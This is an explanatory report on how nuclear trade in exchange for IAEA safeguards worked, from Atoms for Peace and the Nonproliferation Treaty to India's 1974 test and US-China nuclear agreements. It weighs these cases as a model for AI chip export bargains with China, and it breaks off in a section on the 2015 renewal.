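# Civil Nuclear Cooperation in Exchange for Safeguards as a Model for AI Chip Agreements with China

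## The nuclear exchange and the proposed exchange for AI chips

Civil nuclear cooperation is trade between countries in reactors, reactor fuel and the knowledge of how to run them. Since the 1950s, buyers have usually had to promise to keep what they receive out of weapons and to let inspectors check. Most of the inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and applies safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made this condition nearly a worldwide rule. Under the treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons accept safeguards, and Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

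Some researchers now look to this history for help with AI chips, the processors that companies use, usually by the thousand, to build and run large AI models. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China. A chip bargain would loosen such restrictions, giving a state chips, or the technology to make them, in return for limits that others can verify. One possible precedent is the American nuclear agreement with India, completed in 2008, under which India opened a list of civilian facilities to inspectors and kept its nuclear weapons.

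The question is whether a strategic rival will accept verifiable limits in exchange for access to a valuable technology. The rival may not want the technology enough to accept the limits, or it may accept them and then violate them where nobody is monitoring.

### How close a power programme comes to a bomb

A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes. Almost every technology does, including lorries, so it is more useful to know how much of the military purpose the civilian version already serves, which can be expressed as a number for uranium.

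The *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives typical quantities for a year's fuel for one large reactor of 1,000 megawatts. Mines and mills supply 249 tonnes of uranium oxide, which contain 211 tonnes of uranium. Only 0.7% of that is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most reactors need between 3.5% and 5% uranium-235, so the uranium has to be enriched. A chemical plant turns it into a gas, and an enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that a plant links thousands of them together. The plant produces about 24 tonnes of uranium at 4.5% uranium-235, which a fuel factory bakes into ceramic pellets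 and packs into metal rods.

The rods spend about three years in the reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. A year's worth of spent fuel contains about 26 tonnes of uranium oxide, a tonne of radioactive fission products and 280 kilograms of elements heavier than uranium, mainly plutonium. The operator can store the spent fuel or send it to a reprocessing plant, which cuts up the rods, dissolves them in acid and separates out the plutonium. Plutonium makes good reactor fuel, but it can also be used to make bombs.

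Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the two points where a power programme overlaps with a weapons programme. As the National Academies' *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* points out, a country that builds either kind of plant for its own reactors also gains a way to make weapons material.

In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren calculates how much of the enrichment work for a bomb is already done in making reactor fuel. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Producing a kilogram of uranium at 93%, roughly the concentration that weapon designers prefer, takes about 202 units if the plant starts from natural uranium. If it starts from 5% reactor fuel, it needs 19.7 kilograms of fuel, which took 143.6 units to make, and only 58 more units. So 71% of the work towards weapons-grade uranium is done by the time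 the uranium is fit for a power station. The share is this high because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and most of the removal happens before the uranium reaches 5%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while reactor fuel has 19.

The comparison also holds for whole plants. About 2,900 modern centrifuges can fuel one large reactor. By Holdren's figures, the same machines could enrich enough uranium in a year for roughly 15 bombs of the simplest design, or 30 of a more efficient one.

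A country that buys its fuel abroad has no such machines. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use. The danger Holdren describes comes from the centrifuges Iran built itself. Supplier countries therefore control enrichment and reprocessing more strictly than other nuclear technology. According to the former State Department official Mark Goodman in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026), they also try to make the two processes unnecessary by offering reliable supplies of fuel. When President George W. Bush made such an offer in 2004, some governments suspected he was trying to take away their right to the technology.

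### What safeguards can and cannot establish

Safeguards start with a declaration. The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators keep books on everything that enters and leaves, count their stock at intervals and work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors then check the books against their own counts and measurements. This is fairly easy in a reactor, because fuel assemblies can be identified and counted individually, and the difference between the books and the count should be zero. In an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the material is gas, powder or liquid, and some of it sticks to the inside of the pipes. The difference is rarely zero, so inspectors have to assess whether measurement error could explain it.

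Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. They guard against deceptions described in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. The agency's work is extensive overall but limited in any one place. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

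The IAEA plans its inspections around how much missing material should cause alarm. It calls this amount a "significant quantity", which is roughly how much might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 it contains. The spent fuel that one large reactor discharges in a year contains around thirty significant quantities of plutonium, though nobody can use that plutonium without reprocessing the fuel.

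How often inspectors should visit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary puts this conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and at one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel. Inspectors may still not get access in time. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In a February 2026 report, it said it had told Iran at the end of July 2025 that verification of its stock was already overdue.

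The IAEA's choice of significant quantity is partly a budget decision. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states, which have not been eager to pay for more inspections, would have to fund them. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) reports that between 1987 and 2010 the number of significant quantities under safeguards grew fivefold while the number of inspection days stayed roughly constant.

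These measures detect diversion but do not stop it. The IAEA says it aims to deter diversion by detecting it early, and in a booklet from the early 1980s it said plainly that it had "no means of physically preventing" a state from breaking its agreement. Its inspectors also could not search a country for plants that the government had not reported. The agency considered this second limitation tolerable, reasoning that spies and satellites would probably notice any significant secret facility.

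That turned out to be too relaxed, as Iraq accepted inspections and ran a clandestine weapons programme anyway. Roberts counts four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity and finds that the IAEA detected only one, North Korea's, even though it seemed to be meeting its formal detection goals throughout. The cheating mostly happened away from the places where inspectors were counting nuclear material. After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives it more information and access, including to some sites that hold no nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure where this protocol supplements safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material. This record is encouraging but limited, because it includes at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and would not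 include any that went undetected.

The arrangement also benefits exporters. According to a U.S. Department of Energy booklet (2021), safeguards make nuclear trade possible because they reassure sellers that nobody is misusing their goods. A seller of AI chips would want the same reassurance.

### AI chips and what they could report

An AI chip does very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. This would take far too long on a single chip, so developers split the work among thousands. These chips have to exchange results constantly, so they usually sit close together in data centres, with fast cables between them and a great deal of electricity and cooling. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. They are harder to hide than a centrifuge plant,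 whose machines can keep a large reactor in fuel on roughly 2 megawatts, by Holdren's figures. From the outside, though, a data centre for AI can look much like one for anything else.

This concentration makes inspection conceivable. Baker confines the comparison with nuclear arms control to training on industrial numbers of specialised chips, and leaves aside what people might do with a few machines in an office. Within that scope, one part of the inspector's job could be easier than it is with uranium, because inspectors can count chips as they count fuel assemblies, and chips don't leave residue in pipes as uranium does.

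It is harder to know what a chip is being used for. A state that wants a bomb has to move its reactor fuel and enrich it further, or build a reprocessing plant, and both leave physical traces. A chip needs no further processing, so the same rack can train a translation model one week and a targeting system the next with only a change of software. Chips have no equivalent of the 29% of enrichment work still needed to make reactor fuel usable in a bomb, which gives inspectors extra weeks.

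Governance features are meant to narrow this gap. They are functions in the chip, or in the firmware that controls it, that let others verify something about the chip. The simplest kind verifies location. A computer at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signature that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a check could show that a chip had left the country where its owner said it was, but not what the chip was being used for. To help verify use, a feature would have to keep some record of it, such as how many chips worked together and for how long, which inspectors could compare with what the owner had declared.

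An owner who means to cheat will try to tamper with the feature, so inspectors still have to check the hardware at the data centre. An honest owner will worry that the feature or the inspector is there to steal secrets. In 2023, Baker thought that both problems could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only after more research into secure, private and affordable methods. Baker roughly estimated that inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones, assuming that nobody can get round the rules with ordinary commercial chips.

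### The five parts of an exchange

Any exchange of this kind, for reactors or for chips, has five parts: the good supplied, the limit the buyer accepts, the means of checking compliance, the penalty for breach, and the buyer's alternative suppliers.

The type of good traded matters partly because it affects how long the buyer depends on the seller. A reactor operator replaces about a third of the fuel every 12 or 18 months, which gives a foreign supplier regular opportunities to withhold it. A chip keeps working for years after delivery, so the seller's leverage comes mainly from being able to withhold the next, better chip.

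Most parties to the Nonproliferation Treaty have accepted a clear limit, which is to have no nuclear weapons. Nobody has settled on an equivalent for AI. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a certain score on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would have to verify something about the model itself, which takes much more than counting or locating chips.

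Penalties have been a weak point of the nuclear system. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's governing board can cut off assistance, ask for equipment back and report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. According to the booklet from the early 1980s, governments were very reluctant to say in advance what they would do about a breach, and collective sanctions had not been very effective. The Security Council has since imposed sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran, but in 2012 Roberts still found no consensus on how to treat violators.

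The last part, the buyer's other options, affects all the others. In the early 1980s, when nuclear manufacturers were working at half capacity or less, the same booklet warned that competition for orders might lead sellers to ask for weaker safeguards. It also predicted that embargoes would lose their force over time, and said they might even push some countries to build their own nuclear industries, outside any inspection.

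China is an unusual buyer. It is one of the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, so it has never had to give up a weapons programme in exchange for reactors. It accepts safeguards voluntarily. The IAEA inspects only selected facilities, and China may withdraw material from them, according to the agency's conclusions in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. These inspections cannot show, and are not meant to show, that China's nuclear activities as a whole are peaceful. China also has a veto in the Security Council, so it can block the heaviest penalty in the nuclear system.

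China makes its own AI chips, which the telecommunications company Huawei designs and Chinese factories produce. An American refusal to sell therefore leaves China with fewer or worse chips rather than none, and what the United States can ask for in return for selling depends on the size of that shortfall. Domestic production also complicates verification, because inspectors who accounted for every imported chip would still see only part of China's stock. Imports that covered civilian needs could also free Chinese-made chips for military work. This effect, called fungibility, is also a central objection to selling nuclear fuel to a country that keeps a weapons programme.

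## 1953–1978: Atoms for Peace, the Nonproliferation Treaty and India's first test

For the first eight years of the nuclear age, the United States tried to keep the technology to itself. A 1946 law stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the first bombs. This did not delay other countries for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and others were starting to build reactors without American help.

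In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different policy, "Atoms for Peace", to the United Nations. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries with nuclear material would give some of it to a new international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. According to *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022), a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, Eisenhower also had an arms control motive. The Soviet Union could not use the material it gave away in bombs, and the United States could spare more because its stockpile was much larger.

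Eisenhower did not mention inspections, and American negotiators later dropped the idea of a shared pool. The plan to spread the technology survived, but the diplomats designing the IAEA soon saw that a country could accept material for a research reactor and use it for weapons. They therefore gave the agency a second task, to check that this did not happen. In Davenport's account of Roehrlich's argument, the agency needed both tasks to win and keep international support. Countries would get access to the technology in exchange for accepting control over its use. Even so, developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted inspections in order to keep the benefits for themselves.

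Nuclear trade began well before international inspections. In 1954, Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to allow nuclear exports under 123 agreements, named after the relevant section of the act. The United States concluded its first agreements with Canada and Taiwan in 1955, and with Australia and South Korea in 1956. The IAEA opened in 1957, hired its first inspector two years later and carried out its first inspection in 1962. Until then, sellers had to trust the buyer or send their own inspectors.

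The IAEA's early safeguards were item-specific, applying only to listed facilities, equipment or material. In 1964 and 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on rules for inspecting all types of reactor. But a country could still legally run an uninspected reactor alongside an inspected one.

### What the treaty's parties exchanged

By the end of 1964 France and China had also tested bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union now shared an interest in stopping more countries from getting them. Together they chaired the committee that negotiated the Nonproliferation Treaty, wrote the text and decided which amendments to accept. The treaty took effect in 1970.

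In Article II, the treaty's main promise, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them. The promise also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government cannot avoid it by saying its bomb is for peaceful uses such as excavation. The article does not define "manufacture", so a country can collect much of what it would need for a weapon before anyone can say with confidence that it has broken the promise.

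As a check, Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, including material they produced themselves. These comprehensive safeguards went far beyond the inspection of single reactors, but the committee that worked out the details in 1970 softened them considerably. According to Davenport, countries that exported uranium lobbied successfully to exempt raw uranium, and the final guidelines required governments to share only the minimum information that inspectors needed.

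Article III also bars exporters from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any country without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. This rule covers sales to countries outside the treaty, but it requires inspection only of the material connected with the sale. Buyers outside the treaty therefore faced lighter inspection than buyers that had joined, because they could open only the reactor they bought instead of their whole civilian programme.

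In return, countries without nuclear weapons received two commitments. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to help with it. Article VI commits all parties, including those with weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarmament.

Article VI has no deadline, no inspectors and no penalty, and it has been a source of complaint ever since. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the five recognised weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Much of what the sellers promised therefore depended on good faith, whereas the buyers' obligations were definite and open to inspection. Many governments probably joined because their neighbours were giving up nuclear weapons too, a benefit that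 appears in neither article.

### What Article IV promises

The first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and ...". (Article I forbids the weapon states to help others get nuclear weapons.) In the second paragraph, all parties commit to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful uses, especially in countries without nuclear weapons.

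Governments have argued about these two paragraphs since the negotiations, mostly over whether they include a right to enrichment and reprocessing. Countries that claim this right cite the broad words "production and use" and the ban on discrimination, and they note that the treaty does not distinguish sensitive technologies from others. Countries that deny it note that the article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. During the negotiations, several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out a right to fuel cycle technology, but the conference did not adopt them.

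Goodman reports that the United States at the time told other governments they could enrich uranium, and even stockpile it, as long as the plant and its product were under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the US Senate the same in 1968. Goodman concludes that the treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes but does not explicitly grant a right to either.

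This reading is the most convincing, and it makes some of the disagreement look smaller. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia's delegate at the 2026 conference said that the treaty sets no limit on the fuel cycle or enrichment levels, provided the material is under safeguards and stays out of weapons. The British delegate said that the treaty gives no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Both statements can be true, since a government may be free to do something without being entitled to others' help or approval.

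The reading matters more when a country enriches well beyond what its reactors need. Iran told the conference that enriching uranium to 60% is not in itself illegal, because the treaty contains no numerical ceiling. Iran is right about the text, but nearly all the enrichment work for a bomb is finished by 60%, and the American delegate said that Iran had no civilian purpose for such material. Inspectors could measure compliance with a numerical ceiling, but a limit that depends on purpose leaves them to judge intentions.

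Another dispute is whether suppliers have to sell. Developing countries have argued that "the fullest possible exchange" means full access to nuclear technology, and that suppliers who refuse it are breaking the treaty. The word "undertake" does create an obligation, but the obligation is to "facilitate" exchange. The American negotiators said explicitly that it would not override export controls or compel anyone to supply material or technology. The conference also rejected proposals for a duty to supply fuel. The negotiating record supports the suppliers quite strongly on this question.

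Goodman adds that there is little evidence that export controls harmed peaceful programmes. The IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. Over the same period, nuclear power spread from six countries to more than 30. These figures are evidence against the claim that the treaty delivered nothing, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the controls, since nobody knows how much trade there would have been without them, and much of the assistance is for purposes that suppliers seldom refuse, such as cancer treatment.

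The remaining question is how far the right depends on compliance with the treaty. Iran told the 2026 conference that the right is subject to no conditions. That is hard to reconcile with Article IV, which states the right and the words "in conformity with Articles I and II" in the same sentence. Article IV does not mention the safeguards in Article III, so a government could argue that it keeps the right even if it breaches them. But Article III applies in any case, and in 1995 the parties agreed on wording that made the right subject to Articles I, II and III.

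It is less clear who decides that a country has lost the protection of Article IV, since the treaty has no court to settle the matter. In practice the IAEA's governing board, a political body, has decided. In 2003 the agency confirmed that Iran had carried out nuclear activities in secret, and two years later the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Goodman argues that a country that hides nuclear work can no longer expect others to presume that its programme is peaceful. Iran dismisses a board resolution against it as politically motivated and the product of a narrow, divisive vote.

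### The dispute in 2026

The 2026 conference changed none of this. Much of the discussion of Article IV concerned export controls. Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right be justified under the treaty and regularly reviewed by its parties. Canada objected to a draft line about eliminating "undue constraints" because it regards export controls as a way to carry out the treaty and make trade possible. China's ambassador opposed using such controls for "decoupling" or geopolitical ends (Shen, 2026, *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian*). China makes much the same complaint about American controls on chips.

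The conference failed over a paragraph about Iran rather than any of these arguments. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes it as the one paragraph still in brackets in the last draft. It called for a prompt return to compliance with safeguards and ended by stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities.

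The 2026 Nonproliferation Treaty review conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026), the third in a row to do so. Six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026) still listed peaceful uses of nuclear energy among the treaty's unresolved divisions.

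The treaty is still in force, and suppliers still decide for themselves what to sell. An agreement can evidently operate for decades while its parties disagree about what one of its central promises means, but the vagueness then benefits the side with the technology.

### Why the weapon states went uninspected

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article III does not require them to accept safeguards, which is logical because the treaty does not forbid them to make weapons. Even if an inspector found that one of them had diverted plutonium to its arsenal, the diversion would not violate Article II.

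Politics mattered at least as much. The Soviet Union, one of the two countries writing the text, did not want foreign inspectors on its territory.

West Germany, Italy and Japan had no nuclear weapons but did have ambitious nuclear industries, and they saw inspections as a commercial disadvantage. Their companies would have to bear the cost and disruption, and foreign inspectors might steal trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. Some European governments asked to inspect themselves instead. The United States opposed this, as Davenport notes, and needed another way to address the complaint.

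In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those of direct national security significance. He said the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards it would not accept itself. Britain made a similar offer within days.

These voluntary offers were mainly meant to share the burden of inspections. The United States kept the right to decide which plants were eligible, and the IAEA chose only a few of them because it had little reason to spend its budget in a country that already had thousands of warheads. The American agreement did not take effect until 1980. France, the Soviet Union and China later made their own offers, with China's coming in the late 1980s.

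The offer helped bring the industrial countries into the treaty. It shows that a powerful state may open its own facilities when the countries it wants to inspect refuse to be put at a disadvantage. China could well make a similar demand of the United States over data centres, though inspections on Johnson's terms would exclude military ones.

### How India obtained its plutonium

India did not join the treaty, which its leaders considered discriminatory. It had acquired the means to make plutonium long before the treaty existed. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, which started operating in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. The United States sold India about 21 tons of heavy water for it. The reactor's name, CIRUS, combines the initials of Canada, India and the United States.

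Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. India therefore needed neither an enrichment plant nor a foreign supplier of enriched fuel, and it made much of the reactor's fuel from its own uranium.

CIRUS generated no electricity, and its heat output of 40 megawatts was little more than a hundredth of a large power reactor's. But at full use it could produce roughly 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. By the mid-1960s India had also built a reprocessing plant at Trombay to separate the plutonium, using a method that the United States had made public under Atoms for Peace.

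India had promised both suppliers to use what they sold only for peaceful purposes. Neither contract provided for international inspection, since the IAEA did not yet exist. In 1970 the United States warned India that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of the heavy water contract. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent a similar warning the following year. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements based on a hypothetical event.

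On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists exploded a device containing about 6 kilograms of plutonium under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its word.

India's claim that its test was peaceful sounded less absurd in 1974 than it does now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas. Article V of the Nonproliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of such explosions, but the treaty forbade those countries to build the devices themselves, because the same devices could destroy a city. India had not signed the treaty, so it had not violated it. Whether it had broken its contracts depended on the meaning of "peaceful".

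The contracts had other weaknesses. Canada and the United States had no inspectors at Trombay to track the plutonium, and they had little left to withhold by the time they became worried. A reactor does not consume heavy water as it does fuel, although some leaks and must be replaced. In this respect the sale resembled a delivery of chips more than a contract for enriched fuel.

### How the suppliers changed their terms

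Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it in 1976. It had been helping India build two power reactors in Rajasthan. India finished the second one itself, years late, and then built more reactors to a similar design without international inspections. The cut-off set India back, but it also helped create an uninspected domestic industry.

The wider problem was competition among suppliers. In the mid-1970s West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. The Zangger Committee had already published a list of equipment that should trigger safeguards under Article III, but France had not joined the treaty and did not take part in the committee.

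The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada therefore began to meet privately in London, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Davenport treats the group as an example of how far the two superpowers would cooperate against proliferation during the Cold War, when each was arming itself against the other.

The group's first guidelines, which Goodman dates to 1977, closed the gap that India had used. Buyers had to accept safeguards on their imports and promise not to use them in any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. They also had to guard the material against theft and get consent before passing on sensitive items. Suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

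The guidelines did not require comprehensive safeguards. Some members wanted this, but France and West Germany resisted, and the group had no way to overrule them. It adopted the requirement only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and made an exception for India in 2008.

The United States moved sooner. Its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978, made comprehensive safeguards a condition of significant nuclear exports to any country without recognised weapon status. The law's rules are still the basis of American nuclear trade, as Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, set out. A 123 agreement must satisfy nine requirements, which include:

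- safeguards that continue on American exports in perpetuity;
- a ban on using them in explosive devices or for any other military purpose;
- American consent before the buyer transfers them to a third country, or enriches or reprocesses the material;
- an American right to demand everything back, including any plutonium or other bomb-usable material that the buyer produced with it, if the buyer tests a device or ends its safeguards agreement.

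An agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it. Exports also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is independent of the president and applies its own criteria. The law requires exports to stop if a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state tests a nuclear device or seriously violates its safeguards. This provision covers only events after the law was signed, so it did not apply to India's 1974 test.

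Presidents can set aside most of these rules if they determine that following them would seriously harm nonproliferation or American security. They may exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements, authorise an export that the commission has found unacceptable, or waive a cut-off. Congress has a chance to object each time. An ordinary agreement takes effect after a review period unless Congress passes a law against it, but an exempted one needs a law in its favour, which is much harder to get. Although the Act makes its penalties automatic, in practice they therefore depend on political decisions by the president and Congress.

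### The dispute over Tarapur

India was the first serious test of the new law. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply all the enriched fuel for two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, for 30 years. India had agreed to use no other fuel in them and to allow inspections there. The 1978 Act also required safeguards on the rest of India's nuclear program, which India had never accepted, but gave existing customers two years before this condition applied.

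India refused. It said Congress could not change a contract retroactively, and that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer be bound by its own promises. Those included accepting safeguards at Tarapur and getting American consent before reprocessing the spent fuel, which contained a good deal of plutonium.

In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split evenly over one shipment, and Carter approved it. In May 1980, after the grace period ended, the commission unanimously rejected two more, and Carter overruled it. His administration argued that a refusal would endanger existing inspections and damage relations with India. Opponents replied that other buyers would stop taking the law seriously if the country whose test had prompted it was the first to avoid its requirements.

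The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them. Both chambers had to object to stop the shipments, so the fuel went to India.

This settled little, because every later shipment would have raised the same question. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France, which did not yet demand comprehensive safeguards, would supply Tarapur in place of the United States. India continued to allow inspectors at the plant but not in the rest of its programme. When the agreement expired in 1993, India let the inspections at Tarapur continue and bought its next fuel from China.

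## 1985–2026: American nuclear offers to China, North Korea and Iran

While some American officials looked for a way out of the fuel contract with India, others tried to start nuclear trade with China. China had nuclear weapons, opposed the Nonproliferation Treaty and was the only recognised weapon state that had not offered the IAEA anything to inspect. But it planned to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, a market worth an estimated $10–20 billion, according to Kan and Holt's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2007).

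The United States later made nuclear offers to North Korea and Iran. Both accepted some limits, as China had, but it is hard to tell whether the three governments did so to get the technology, because each offer came with something else they wanted, such as better relations with Washington or relief from sanctions.

### China: reactors without mandatory inspections

The United States and China began negotiating a 123 agreement on civil nuclear cooperation in 1981. Officials initialled it in front of President Ronald Reagan in Beijing in April 1984, and the two governments signed it in July 1985. The agreement allowed American companies to apply for licences to sell China reactors, components and fuel. China promised not to use any of these, or any material it produced with them, for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.

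The United States and China had trouble agreeing on enrichment and reprocessing, because China believed the American consent requirement infringed its sovereignty. They eventually agreed to consult each other and seek long-term arrangements, and the United States promised to consider Chinese requests favourably. The acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Reagan that a clear statement of American consent rights would have been better.

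The United States also wanted IAEA safeguards on whatever it sold to China. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, reported that the Chinese "adamantly refused". As a recognised weapon state, China was exempt from the 1978 rule on comprehensive safeguards. The agreement declared bilateral safeguards unnecessary too, and provided instead for exchanges of information and visits by American officials. The two governments initialled the detailed arrangements in 1987 but did not sign them until 1998. Under these arrangements, Americans would visit the reactors once a year, and if they found a discrepancy, the governments would consult about changing the number of visits.

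Representative Edward Markey, the agreement's main critic in Congress, pointed out that even Britain had accepted safeguards on American exports. Representative Stephen Solarz argued that China could help other countries build bombs with or without the agreement, so the United States had little to lose and might draw China into the system. Markey asked how the United States could then demand restraint from Pakistan or India.

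Solarz had identified the real danger, which was that China was helping other countries make nuclear weapons. China did not need American reactors to make its own, but it had given Pakistan nuclear material and expertise, and possibly a weapon design. The agreement therefore most needed a limit on China's own exports, but it contained none and relied on spoken assurances. By Markey's account, the American negotiator wrote down his own understanding of China's export policy, and Chinese officials nodded.

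Congress let the agreement take effect in December 1985 but blocked all exports until the president certified that the visits would be effective and that China had given more information about its nonproliferation policy. Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made that certification. In 1990, after the Chinese army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation by law and added another condition, an assurance that China was not helping any other country get nuclear weapons.

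China's policy changed over the same years. It joined the IAEA in January 1984, during the negotiations, and the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1996 it emerged that a Chinese state company had sold 5,000 ring magnets, which are centrifuge parts, to Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. The United States decided against sanctions after China promised not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities. In October 1997, two weeks before President Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington, China joined the Zangger Committee of nuclear exporters. It also promised in a confidential letter not to start new nuclear projects in Iran. It cancelled the sale of a uranium conversion plant to Iran and suspended the sale of two power reactors. President Bill Clinton signed the certification in January 1998, and the trade opened in March, almost 13 years after the two countries signed the agreement.

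These changes lasted, at least towards Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, a 2015 update of Kan and Holt's report, reviewed public American intelligence reports for 1997 to 2011 and found no Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran. But cancelling the conversion plant did not stop it, because Iran already had the Chinese design and built the plant itself. Private Chinese companies also kept selling useful equipment to Iran and North Korea, and China kept building reactors in Pakistan, which the United States considered a breach of China's commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

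The reactor trade was probably only part of the reason for China's commitments. China asked for the agreement to be put into effect, and the timing of its promises in 1997 suggests that it wanted something in return. But it could already buy reactors from France and Russia, whereas it needed American cooperation for a successful summit, the first formal one in the United States for 12 years. China's accession to the treaty in 1992 is even harder to attribute to the trade, which was then suspended with no end in sight.

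American leverage seems to have been greatest before the trade opened. Afterwards the two governments argued for five years over whether China would promise not to pass American technology on to other countries. The United States wanted a blanket assurance, while China offered assurances case by case. By April 2000 the Department of Energy was holding up 16 export applications because of this dispute. The first licence the State Department reported to Congress, also in 2000, was for tantalite ore.

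### The 2015 renewal and Ford's criticism

In 2007, the American company Westinghouse, by then mostly Japanese-owned, agreed to supply China with four of its newest reactors for $8 billion. The price included the technology, so that Chinese companies could eventually build the reactors themselves.

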